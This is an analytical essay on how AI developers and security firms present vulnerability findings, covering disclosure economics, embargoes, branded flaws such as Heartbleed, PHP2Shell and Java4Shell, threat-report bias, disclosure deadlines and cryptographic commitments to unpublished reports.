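Milgrom also considered buyers who have time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and sensible buyers assume that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. A developer that has found thousands of flaws can describe only a handful in a blog post. Readers should assume that these examples are the most favourable to the developer rather than typical.

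Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would affect their company's share price. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. Silence still lowers the share price, but not enough to make every manager with bad news disclose it.

An embargo gives a developer a similar excuse. A responsible developer keeps the details of any unpatched flaw secret, whether it is serious or trivial. Readers therefore cannot tell if the developer is protecting users or hiding a disappointing result.

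Suppose a developer has found 200 flaws, with seriousness spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half are under embargo. The developer could publish the other 100, but it wants each flaw to appear as serious as possible, so it publishes a flaw only if it is more serious than readers assume an undescribed one to be. That cut-off is about 41, because the 100 embargoed flaws average 50 and the 41 that the developer chooses to withhold average about 20, which makes the average for all undescribed flaws about 41. The developer therefore publishes 59 flaws with an average seriousness of about 71, although the average for all 200 is 50.

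In general, if a share u of the flaws is under embargo, the cut-off is

100 × √u / (1 + √u)

Even when only a small share of findings is under embargo, the developer can hide many weak ones. With 1 per cent under embargo it can hide everything below 9, and with 10 per cent everything below 24. By late May about 86 per cent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched. If all of those were under embargo, the cut-off would be 48. There is no sign that Anthropic hid weak findings, and it published figures for each stage of its review. But a developer could have hidden them without arousing much suspicion.

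Careful readers in this example estimate the danger correctly on average, because they allow for what the developer might be hiding. Readers who take the 59 published flaws as typical will overestimate it.

The excuse also expires. Under a 90-day policy like Anthropic's, silence a year later deserves much less trust than silence in the first month.

A developer may be able to choose the test and also hide the result. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who can do both and can always claim that a failed test produced no result. They predict that this seller will choose a simple pass-or-fail test that is too easy to pass. Sellers who already have favourable private information about their product, however, choose harder tests to set themselves apart. A developer with an exceptionally capable model might therefore test it on difficult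 targets.

In DeMarzo and colleagues' basic model, the seller no longer prefers particular tests if buyers can see which test it chose, even when it reports no result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside reviewers working inside AI companies, discusses a partial form of this disclosure, in which reviewers would publish the purpose and dates of their assessment but none of the findings. Readers would know that an assessment had taken place, but the developer could still cite confidentiality as a reason for withholding the findings.

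### What pushes the other way

Developers also have reasons to avoid exaggeration. A developer that frightens large customers with a false claim may lose them when their contracts come up for renewal, but only if they find out that the claim was false. Dulleck and colleagues tested several safeguards in a laboratory market for credence goods. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment helped a great deal, but letting them build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices but did not make treatment more efficient unless sellers were liable. Reputation should work better for flaw counts than for predictions about what attackers will do, because patches and CVE entries eventually let outsiders check some of the flaws.

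Competitors have the skill and the motive to expose false claims, at least about models they can use. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gain when customers believe that AI attacks are a serious danger. We would expect them to argue about whose model is best but agree that everyone needs protection. Sam Altman's attack on Anthropic's warnings in April is a partial exception, though OpenAI was issuing similar warnings by August.

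The law discourages some kinds of exaggeration more than others. Investors or customers may sue over a false statement of fact, which is a particular worry for a company about to sell shares. Suing over a favourable choice of test or a prediction that attacks will get worse would be much harder. Fear of lawsuits may also make a developer slower to admit that its own model has caused harm.

Safety rules give developers a reason to understate their models' capabilities, because their frameworks call for extra precautions when those capabilities cross a threshold. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The review found no commitment to publish evaluation reports when models are deployed. A high rating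 can therefore bring government attention, expensive safeguards and a delayed release, while a lower one may attract little scrutiny.

A developer could gain by making a model sound powerful in its marketing and manageable in its formal risk assessment. But a high risk rating also advertises the model and can justify charging more for restricted access, which weakens the incentive to give a low one. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities is evidence against the view that developers simply rate their models too low.

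Like the security firm in Kannan and Telang's model, an AI developer gains when customers fear attacks in general. But it loses when they blame its own models or doubt its products, so the direction of any distortion in its reports should depend on what they cover. The predictions below describe tendencies across many reports, and a single report could easily show the opposite.

| Subject | Expected distortion | What would count against the prediction |
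|---|---|---|
| Number and severity of flaws found | Overstated, especially in early counts | Outside reviewers confirm nearly all the ratings, or raise them as often as they lower them |
| Ability to attack well-defended systems | Overstated | Developers give most prominence to tests on hard targets with the usual defences on |
| Danger from AI attacks in general | Overstated by all the sellers | Equally well-informed experts with nothing to sell give equally strong warnings, or attacks turn out worse than the sellers predicted |
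| False alarms and minor findings | Understated, with embargoes as cover | Flaws disclosed after an embargo are as serious, on average, as those the developer first chose to describe |
| Weaknesses of the developer's security products | Understated | Developers regularly publish unfavourable results, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Harm caused by the developer's own models | Understated or reported late | Developers usually disclose incidents promptly and before outsiders discover them |
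| Formal risk ratings that trigger costly duties | Understated compared with marketing | Developers choose the higher rating in doubtful cases, even when it delays a release |

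## How have security firms used named flaws and threat reports to sell?

Security firms have worked under these incentives for much longer than AI developers have. They often publish a promising vulnerability as a branded flaw, with a memorable name and usually a logo or website. They also publish reports on who is attacking whom. Both help defenders and advertise the firm. For the older cases, it is now fairly clear how serious each danger was and who profited from the warning.

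### Heartbleed, a name that helped

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Neel Mehta of Google told the OpenSSL team about Heartbleed on 1 April 2014. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish firm that sold tools for testing software, found it independently a day or two later while improving one of those tools. Codenomicon chose the name, commissioned a logo of a bleeding heart and registered a website before OpenSSL published the flaw and a fix on 7 April.

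The Heartbleed website named the Codenomicon product that had led to the discovery, so it was partly an advertisement. But the alarm was justified. Within days, a thief used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The flaw's name conveyed the danger better than its score in the US National Vulnerability Database, which was only 5.0 out of 10. Administrators who went by that score would have given Heartbleed low priority.

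The attention to Heartbleed also helped OpenSSL, which had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Google, Microsoft and other large users soon began funding it. Synopsys, a much bigger software company, bought Codenomicon the following year. Outsiders cannot tell how much Heartbleed added to the price.

### Publicity before the facts

In 2016, SerNet publicised a flaw called Badlock three weeks before the details came out. SerNet is a German company that sells support for Samba, a free program for sharing files between computers. One of its employees, Stefan Metzmacher, who also helps to develop Samba, found the flaw, which affected both Samba and Windows. Samba's developers and Microsoft had months to prepare fixes. On 22 March SerNet put up a website with the flaw's name and a logo, and told administrators to be ready to patch on 12 April. SerNet's Johannes Loxen acknowledged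 that marketing for the company was a side effect.

Badlock was a real flaw, but less serious than the advance publicity had suggested. It scored 7.1 out of 10 for severity, Microsoft rated it "important" rather than "critical", and an attacker first had to intercept traffic between two computers. Critics renamed it Sadlock. The early notice helped administrators plan, but they couldn't judge whether the flaw was serious enough to justify setting aside a day for it. SerNet received three weeks of attention while nobody outside the embargo could contradict it.

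MedSec, a small firm that studied the security of medical devices, profited more directly from the flaws it found. These were in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators, and in the home transmitters that send their readings to doctors. MedSec took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, in return for part of the profit. Muddy Waters published them in August 2016, leaving out the details an attacker would need. Neither firm told St. Jude beforehand. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5 per cent on the day of publication.

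Researchers at the University of Michigan soon disputed part of the evidence, saying that a device that seemed to have crashed might only have been disconnected from a heart. But in January 2017 the US government confirmed a flaw in the transmitter, with a severity score of 8.9, and St. Jude released a fix. Later that year Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, offered new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Regulators knew of no patients harmed by an attacker.

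MedSec's stake was a good reason to check its claims, but much of what it said was true. The stronger objection is to the timing, because patients knew about the danger for more than four months before anyone could fix it.

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security consultancy, gave the chipmaker AMD about a day's notice before publishing 13 flaws under names such as Ryzenfall and Masterkey. CTS warned readers that it might have a financial interest in the shares of companies it wrote about. On the same day Viceroy Research, which bets on falling share prices, declared AMD's shares worthless, but they barely moved. Trail of Bits, which CTS had paid to check the work in advance, confirmed that the flaws existed, and AMD agreed about a week later. However, an attacker could use them only after gaining administrator rights on the machine, which would already allow serious harm.

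Investors probably treated the two cases differently because they could understand the administrator requirement within hours, whereas hardly any could test a pacemaker. Unlike Muddy Waters, an AI developer about to sell shares wants the price to rise. But it too can gain on the day of an announcement, long before outsiders can check the claim.

### Do named flaws get fixed faster?

Heartbleed is one of the best-measured named flaws. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites using encryption were vulnerable at first. That share had fallen to about 11 per cent two days after the flaw was disclosed, and to about 3 per cent two months later.

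That is very fast, but the name may not have been the reason. Heartbleed was also severe, easy to exploit and simple to patch. Owners were much slower to replace their certificates, which they also needed to do because an attacker might already have copied a site's keys. Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that three weeks after publication, owners had not reissued about 73 per cent of the vulnerable certificates. Most owners seem to have taken only the easier step of patching, although the publicity covered both.

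A plain email to the people who run vulnerable systems may achieve more than a name and logo for the flaw. Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, when most administrators must have heard of it, Durumeric's team, which had nothing to sell, emailed the operators of some networks that were still vulnerable. It left others alone for comparison. Roughly a week later, about 40 per cent of the first group's machines had a fix, compared with 27 per cent of the second group's.

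Isolating the effect of a name requires comparing named and unnamed flaws that were equally dangerous and equally easy to patch. This is difficult because people who find flaws mostly name the ones they already consider important.

In 2020 Leigh Metcalf of CERT, the Carnegie Mellon team, announced Vulnonym, a program that gave each new CVE a neutral name made of an adjective and a noun. The names were meant to be easier to remember than numbers without implying anything about severity. But when every flaw has a name, having one doesn't show which flaw to fix first. Finders who wanted attention had no reason to use the neutral names and kept choosing their own.

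### PHP2Shell and 70 per cent of websites

Two of the most heavily promoted flaws of autumn 2026 have names that recall Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library that attackers exploited very easily and on a huge scale. Someone who finds a much less dangerous flaw can put "Shell" in its name, and readers may still think of Log4Shell.

PHP is a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI credited Calif, a Californian security firm, with finding a critical flaw through Patch the Planet, and Google's subsidiary Wiz with independently finding both flaws. Calif dates its discovery to 1 August. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the maintainers and their partners spent about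 two months on the response, and that OpenAI later drew a five-stage disclosure plan from it.

The publicity was elaborate. Much of Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) is a comic strip, which appears below links to coverage in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. OpenAI called PHP2Shell "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026) and filed its announcement under "Product" as well as "Security". Headlines, including the one on CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026), referred to 70 per cent of the world's websites.

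That is roughly the share of websites that use PHP, which is very different from the share an attacker could take over. Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer, examined the best public exploit available two days after the release in *I want my Wednesday back*. The attacker had to know exactly which build of PHP a site was running, and several requests in a row had to reach the same worker process, one of many on a busy server. Luitjes estimated that guessing would take days and that the site's owner would probably notice.

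Attackers also had to get past address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard protection that makes it hard to predict where a program keeps things in memory. Greig (2026) wrote in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* on 23 October that dozens of experts knew of no successful attack, and that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

Security companies had meanwhile reported attacks that they could not confirm. Sophos announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell and withdrew the link two days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both companies sell protection, and both errors made the danger look greater. But haste could explain the errors just as well as commercial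 interest could, and both companies corrected themselves publicly within days.

Part of the confusion was over the word "exploitation". Marcus Hutchins of Expel, which sells security monitoring, told Greig that some companies meant targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others were just counting attempts with exploits that did not work. The second count can grow very large without a single break-in. By 26 October, decoy servers run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 PHP2Shell requests from more than 600 addresses.

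Even so, the sceptics were right only about the speed and scale of the attacks. Adel Karimi of Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys set up to make the attack easy. Trail of Bits built an exploit but kept it private, and its chief executive, Dan Guido, said it worked against normal configurations. A later summary by the threat-tracking site OffSeq lists confirmed attacks, including some on Palo Alto Networks' own devices. The headlines exaggerated how many websites were in immediate danger, but the flaws were dangerous and delay could have caused serious harm.

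### Java4Shell, found in an hour

Calif announced its next named flaw four weeks later. According to Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026), the firm had realised that many people did not know what PHP was, so it "decided to go after something a little more familiar". This is an unusually frank account of choosing a target with the audience in mind, though it may be half a joke, and software that everyone uses does deserve the most scrutiny.

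Java is a programming language used for much of the software in banks, airlines and hospitals. The flaw was in a fast routine for decoding data in OpenJDK, the most popular free program for running Java. Calif told Oracle, which develops Java, about the flaw in October, and Oracle released a fix on 17 November, the day Calif published. The main claims were accurate, but each needs a qualification.

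| Headline claim | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Severity of 9.2 out of 10, or "critical" | Calif assigned the score, using version 4 of CVSS. VulnCheck describes the flaw as only "high" unless one uses that version |
| Java runs at 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies | The faulty code runs only on certain processors, mainly recent Intel and AMD server chips. ARM chips, which are common in some clouds, are safe |
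| An attacker without a password can take over a server | The attacker must get data to the faulty routine, defeat ASLR and adapt the attack to each application |
| Found in about an hour for less than $200 | The $200 paid for AI use, not for an expert's time. The first working exploit took two more hours, and no single exploit works everywhere |

Condon (2026) explained the processor limits in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, written for VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about vulnerabilities. Her colleagues reproduced the flaw and found that crashing a vulnerable server was easy once they could reach the faulty routine, but taking control of it was much harder. She expected attackers to find ways into particular applications rather than exploit the flaw widely. A hospital that cannot tolerate a server crash might reasonably worry more about that attack than about a takeover.

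Wiz took a more alarming view. In *CVE-2026-114938 OpenJDK RCE (Java4Shell)*, Schwartz and Bar (2026) said they had proved that remote attacks were feasible against standard applications, including Jenkins and Confluence, which many software teams use. Calif had demonstrated takeovers of both in their default configurations. These results are consistent with Condon's view that the flaw was exploitable with a lot of work.

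AI may also be reducing that work. *После PHP2Shell — Java4Shell* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Calif asked a second engineer, Jenish Rakholiya, to make the exploit more reliable. Rakholiya did not know Java's internals well, but finished in three or four days, rather than weeks, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The need to tailor each attack therefore gives less protection than it would have a few years ago, at least against skilled attackers.

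Kovacs (2026) reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that, two days after publication, companies were seeing attempts to use the flaw but had confirmed no successful attacks. SecurityWeek gave the page a blunter title for browsers and search engines, "Exploited in the Wild".

### Which model gets the credit?

Helping to find a famous flaw is good evidence of what a model can do, so AI developers have a stake in who gets the credit. In the case of PHP2Shell, OpenAI was careful to say that Calif had found a flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline of Fortune's *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) left out Calif and Wiz. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) credited researchers using models from OpenAI and Google.

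In Calif's own history of the discovery, people played a much larger part. Someone reported the underlying memory problem to PHP's developers in 2020, and professional auditors found it again in 2024. It stayed unfixed because nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it. Calif's researchers found the dangerous form after asking questions suggested by Stefan Esser's 2004 work on PHP. The AI-assisted work was still impressive because it turned a dismissed bug into a working attack, but a reader of the headlines would think that a model had noticed something no human ever had.

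Accounts differ on which OpenAI tool was used to find Java4Shell. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Quang Luong of Calif found the flaw with Codex, OpenAI's general programming tool. TechSpot credited GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted security model. They could both be right, since Codex can run different models. However, Calif reported the flaw to Oracle in October and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, so TechSpot's account requires Calif to have had early access. That is possible, because OpenAI had already made Calif a partner in Patch the Planet.

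It matters to a buyer which kind of model found the flaw. If a widely available model found it for $200, attackers can probably find similar flaws, and defenders need to patch faster. If finding it required a restricted model, attackers may be further behind, and the story is a better advertisement for OpenAI's most expensive security product.

### How loud should the alarm be?

By December some defenders had had enough. Shubham Shah, a security researcher, complained that finders were turning every obscure flaw into a media event. In Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, he warned that exhausted defenders would respond more slowly when a truly dangerous flaw arrived. He proposed two tests before anyone tells defenders to drop everything:

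- how likely the flaw is to lead to break-ins on a mass scale;
- how easy it is to exploit, for example with one or two requests rather than a huge amount of traffic and some luck.

Log4Shell passes both tests. Shah thinks that PHP2Shell and Java4Shell fail them, though he agrees that everyone should install the patches.

Shah also has commercial interests. He co-founded Assetnote, which helps companies find weak points in their internet-facing systems, and his research team at Searchlight Cyber concentrates on flaws that could cause mass break-ins. His tests would reserve the most publicity for the kind of flaw his team looks for. The team had also found the Java flaw by 22 September but had not reported it because its impact seemed too small. Shah called this a shame. At least two groups had found the same flaw within weeks of each other, so attackers might well have found it too.

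Other critics had something to sell too. Condon wrote that flaws "teased in advance" looked more like marketing than sincere risk analysis, a criticism that would have applied to Badlock. By six o'clock that evening, VulnCheck was offering customers a full exploit for Java4Shell. During the PHP2Shell scare, her colleague Spencer McIntyre had called many public exploits "garbage" and said VulnCheck knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could get past ASLR as its own did. Playing down a danger can therefore also help a firm sell, if it makes the firm look more expert than its rivals.

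Some companies that urged immediate patching also sold products to detect or block attacks. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) told organisations to patch at once and pointed the company's customers to detection signatures. Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security told Otto that the barriers to exploiting Java4Shell were "clearly surmountable", and recommended controls of the kind Oligo sells, which could block attacks while patches were rolled out. But the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which sells nothing, also called for immediate patching of both the Java and PHP flaws.

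Immediate patching can make sense even when a successful attack is unlikely. For example, an emergency weekend might cost a hospital $15,000 more than patching on the normal schedule, and a break-in might cost it $5 million. The emergency work would then pay for itself if waiting raised the chance of a break-in by more than 0.3 percentage points. Waiting could easily add more risk than that for a hospital that somebody particularly wants to attack, even if the flaw fails Shah's test of mass exploitation.

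Shah's complaint is stronger when alarms are frequent. Ten such weekends cost $150,000, and staff who work them have less time for other flaws that may be more dangerous. Shah gives no measurements of fatigue, so it is unknown how much the autumn's alarms slowed anyone down. Sanabria, a security analyst, suggested in the second week of PHP2Shell that the hype might have got defenders the support they needed to patch critical systems. Both effects are plausible, though hype probably wins less support each time an alarm comes to nothing.

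People who find flaws could make the choice easier for administrators by putting the preconditions in the headline. "Critical on recent Intel and AMD servers" is short enough, and many administrators would have known from it straight away whether they needed to cancel their plans.

### What threat reports leave out

Reports about attackers can mislead even when every attack in them happened. In *A tale of two cybers* (2020), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay tested this on 629 reports that security companies published between 2009 and 2019. Only 82 (13 per cent) discussed targeted attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and 22 made such an attack their main subject.

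The three researchers argue that security companies concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims because those reports attract customers who can pay, and a small human rights group is a poor sales prospect. Another explanation is that companies mostly see attacks on the computers they already protect, and activists rarely buy expensive protection. In that case, companies would not be leaving anyone out deliberately, but policymakers who relied on their reports would still underestimate the danger to people with little money.

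Deibert also has a stake in the subject. He directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which investigates attacks on civil society and benefits when people recognise that these attacks matter. But the reports are public, so other researchers can check the counts.

AI developers' misuse reports are limited in a similar way. A developer sees what attackers do with its own models and can say much less about those who use a competitor's model or run one on their own computers. A rise in reported misuse could therefore mean more attacks, better detection or more customers.

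An embarrassing recent example is a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and staff of Safe Security, which sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk. They examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and said AI was behind 80 per cent of them. They also recommended more automated defences, which Safe sells.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called the findings ridiculous, and Hutchins was equally dismissive. The paper linked almost every major ransomware group to AI without good evidence that the groups had used it in the attacks. MIT took the paper down that autumn and said it was an early version under revision. By then it had been public for months, and MIT's name had lent authority to a figure that suited the company's sales pitch. Critics could refute the paper fairly quickly because it named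 the criminal groups, some of which specialists had followed for years. A bare percentage based on a company's private data would have been much harder to refute.

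## What must someone who finds a flaw do, and what do the rules leave out?

Outsiders can check a claim about a software flaw only after they see the details, and the rules of coordinated disclosure determine how long they wait. Most of these rules are policies that finders write for themselves, not laws, so an AI developer largely decides how long its evidence stays secret.

### From discovery to advisory

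CVE-2026-109618, one of the two PHP2Shell flaws, shows how a flaw can remain unfixed after it is reported. Auditors reported the underlying mistake in 2024, but PHP's security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a repair, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Some options would have broken existing websites, and others might have given attackers a new way to crash servers. Work kept stalling until Calif's discovery in August.

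Someone who finds a flaw normally begins by privately telling the maintainers how to reproduce it. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls such a report "a claim, not a verdict", and the maintainers then check the problem for themselves.

If the flaw is real, the maintainers write and test a patch, obtain a CVE number and often warn the companies that distribute their software. They then publish the patch with an advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do. Finders often hold back the full technical details for a few more weeks.

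PHP's maintainers and their partners planned to reveal the flaws when the patches became available. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they kept the flaws secret for most of the 81 days between Calif's discovery and the release on 21 October, but the process broke down at the end. The PHP Foundation had to post information earlier than planned, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The foundation's guide had advised projects to announce only that a security release was coming and its date, because vague hints about the problem encourage people to look for it.

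### How long the maker gets

How long a software maker has to fix a flaw before it is made public depends on who found it. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre, has one of the shortest standard deadlines. Google Project Zero, which looks for zero-days in widely used products, made 90 days the industry norm. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 90 days for flaws reported in 2026 but much less from January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws in other people's software, sets no deadline.

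| Policy | Normal deadline | Main exceptions | Full details once a patch exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report, with or without a patch | Sooner or later for active attacks, very serious threats or flaws in a shared standard | No set wait |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw; up to 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready | 30 days after the patch |
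| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 14 extra days for a maker who is making progress; longer in unusual cases | About 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw; 14 extra days for a maker who is making progress; longer for unusually complex repairs | About 30 days after the patch |
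| OpenAI | None; normally waits for the maker's consent | May publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maker does not respond or act | No set wait |

If Calif reported the PHP flaw on the day it found it, the patch would have met a 90-day deadline but missed CERT/CC's deadline by 36 days and Anthropic's new one by 51. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow exceptions in difficult cases.

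Anthropic and OpenAI have responded in opposite ways to AI's growing ability to find software flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open because the company expected AI to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix. Anthropic has replaced its old deadline with ones between a third and a half as long. Either company could be right, because when flaws are easier to find, attackers are more likely to rediscover them and long repair queues are more likely to form.

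Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have very different effects on the checking of capability claims. Under Anthropic's old policy, a serious flaw patched on the last day could stay partly secret for 135 days after the report, and the new policy cuts this to 60. OpenAI's evidence can stay secret for as long as the maker withholds consent, unless one of the exceptions applies.

Strict deadlines can also hurt users. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Project Zero added the 14-day extension the following month. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* mentions the quarrel between the two companies in its account of Anthropic's disclosures.

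Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has also publicly announced the report. The announcement gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. The main purpose is to alert companies that build on the faulty software, because they often learn of patches late. Google said that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, would follow the same trial policy.

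This early notice makes Google's claims easier to check. If Google says Big Sleep has found 50 flaws, outsiders can count the notices and later see how many led to a patch. The notices may also help attackers choose where to look. That risk was small when finding a flaw took an expert months, but it is probably growing.

### What the standard and the law add

ISO/IEC 29147 is an international standard on vulnerability disclosure, written mainly for software makers. Under the standard, they should provide a way to receive reports, acknowledge and follow up on them, and publish useful advisories. It sets no universal deadline, and it binds only companies that adopt it or sign a contract that requires it.

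The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a law, and it binds companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. From December 2027, it will have to report flaws it finds in components, including open-source ones, to their maintainers.

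An AI developer has these duties for its own products, such as an app that customers install, but not for somebody else's software merely because its model finds a flaw in it. In either case, a flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger the 24-hour warning. Neither the standard nor the Act requires a developer to support its public claims about how well its model finds flaws.

### Who hears first under OpenAI's plan

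OpenAI's October plan is for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes five stages, each of which brings in more people:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. They include distributors that must adapt the fix to older versions, hosting companies and security vendors that write rules to block attacks.
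3. Governments join. For PHP these included CISA, the US national cyber director's office, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force and foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, everyone gets guidance and the responders keep helping.

Who gets early notice depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. OpenAI says the same criteria should apply to comparable organisations, and that maintainers make the final decision. Each organisation should receive only what its job requires, which ranges from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit.

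The finder's customers and partners can still gain an advantage. A security vendor that learns of the flaw in the second stage can have a blocking rule ready on release day, while a competitor that learns of it with the public can only start work that day. OpenAI named Wiz and Cloudflare among the partners that helped prepare protections for PHP before disclosure. Cloudflare sells a service that filters attacks on websites, so its early knowledge could protect its customers and give other companies a reason to become customers.

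Wiz is a different case because it found both PHP flaws independently, without being told about them. It also belongs to Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so its role counts against the suspicion that OpenAI works only with commercial allies.

Giving maintainers the final say is a useful safeguard, but a small team may find it hard to refuse the company that supplies its AI models and pays for its outside engineers. There is no sign that OpenAI pressured PHP's maintainers. Under OpenAI's policy, its disclosure team must also check whether OpenAI itself uses the faulty software. Any responsible company would do this, but it means OpenAI can protect its own systems before other users know about the flaw.

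Telling every security vendor would be fairer but would make leaks more likely. If each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten organisations and about 40 per cent with fifty. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance wide early notice against this risk.

Contracts can further limit who learns about a flaw. Early partners in Project Glasswing had confidentiality agreements covering their work with Mythos Preview. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent dangers. Anthropic said partners had asked for the agreements, and that it had since adapted them so that key information could be shared broadly.

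### A total today and the evidence later

These rules all cover the details of flaws but not claims about the tool that found them, so a developer can immediately announce how many flaws its tool found and withhold the evidence for months.

Anthropic did this when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, but said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched and that they could discuss only a small fraction. They acknowledged that this made some claims difficult to verify. OpenAI's August announcement of more than 400 flaws in an unnamed operating system kernel was also difficult for readers to verify.

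The wait can be much longer than the deadline, because the deadline runs from when the finder reports the flaw rather than when it finds it. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, of which it had reported 5,087. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many others are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

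Some of this delay has a good reason. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and its policy is to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. But a flaw in the queue can count towards the headline total before any deadline for publishing it has started.

### How to prove you have a report without showing it

A cryptographic commitment narrows this gap. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of its report now and the report itself later, so readers can confirm that it already had the report when it published the fingerprint.

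A simplified version uses only arithmetic. Computers store every file as a number, usually a very large one. Suppose the developer's report is the number 2,741.

1. The developer squares 2,741, which gives 7,513,081.
2. It divides the result by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, 3,412. This is the fingerprint.
3. It publishes 3,412 and sends the report privately to the maintainers.
4. After the patch, it publishes 2,741. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the answer is 3,412.

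This toy fingerprint is easy to defeat. An attacker with a computer could instantly recover the report by trying every possible number. And because 7,232 also produces 3,412, the developer could write a more impressive report later and pretend to have committed to that one.

Anthropic fingerprints the report with SHA-3, a standard method. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a report from its SHA-3 fingerprint alone, or to write a different report with the same fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint. The report must still be long and detailed, because an attacker could guess the text of a short, predictable one and check each guess against the fingerprint.

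The April announcement contained 15 of these fingerprints. They covered flaws and exploits in web browsers, operating systems, cryptographic libraries, a phone's lock screen and a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each fingerprint with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. By 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, Anthropic had replaced none of them, although it was still within its limit.

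Anthropic has since named a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in Rust, that resembles one described in April. The later disclosure uses a different fingerprint, so readers need the original document to confirm that the two flaws are the same.

In May Anthropic started a much larger public ledger with one fingerprint per finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry first shows only a fingerprint and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the entry also shows its status and severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, the project's name and the type of flaw are added, usually with the full document needed to check the fingerprint.

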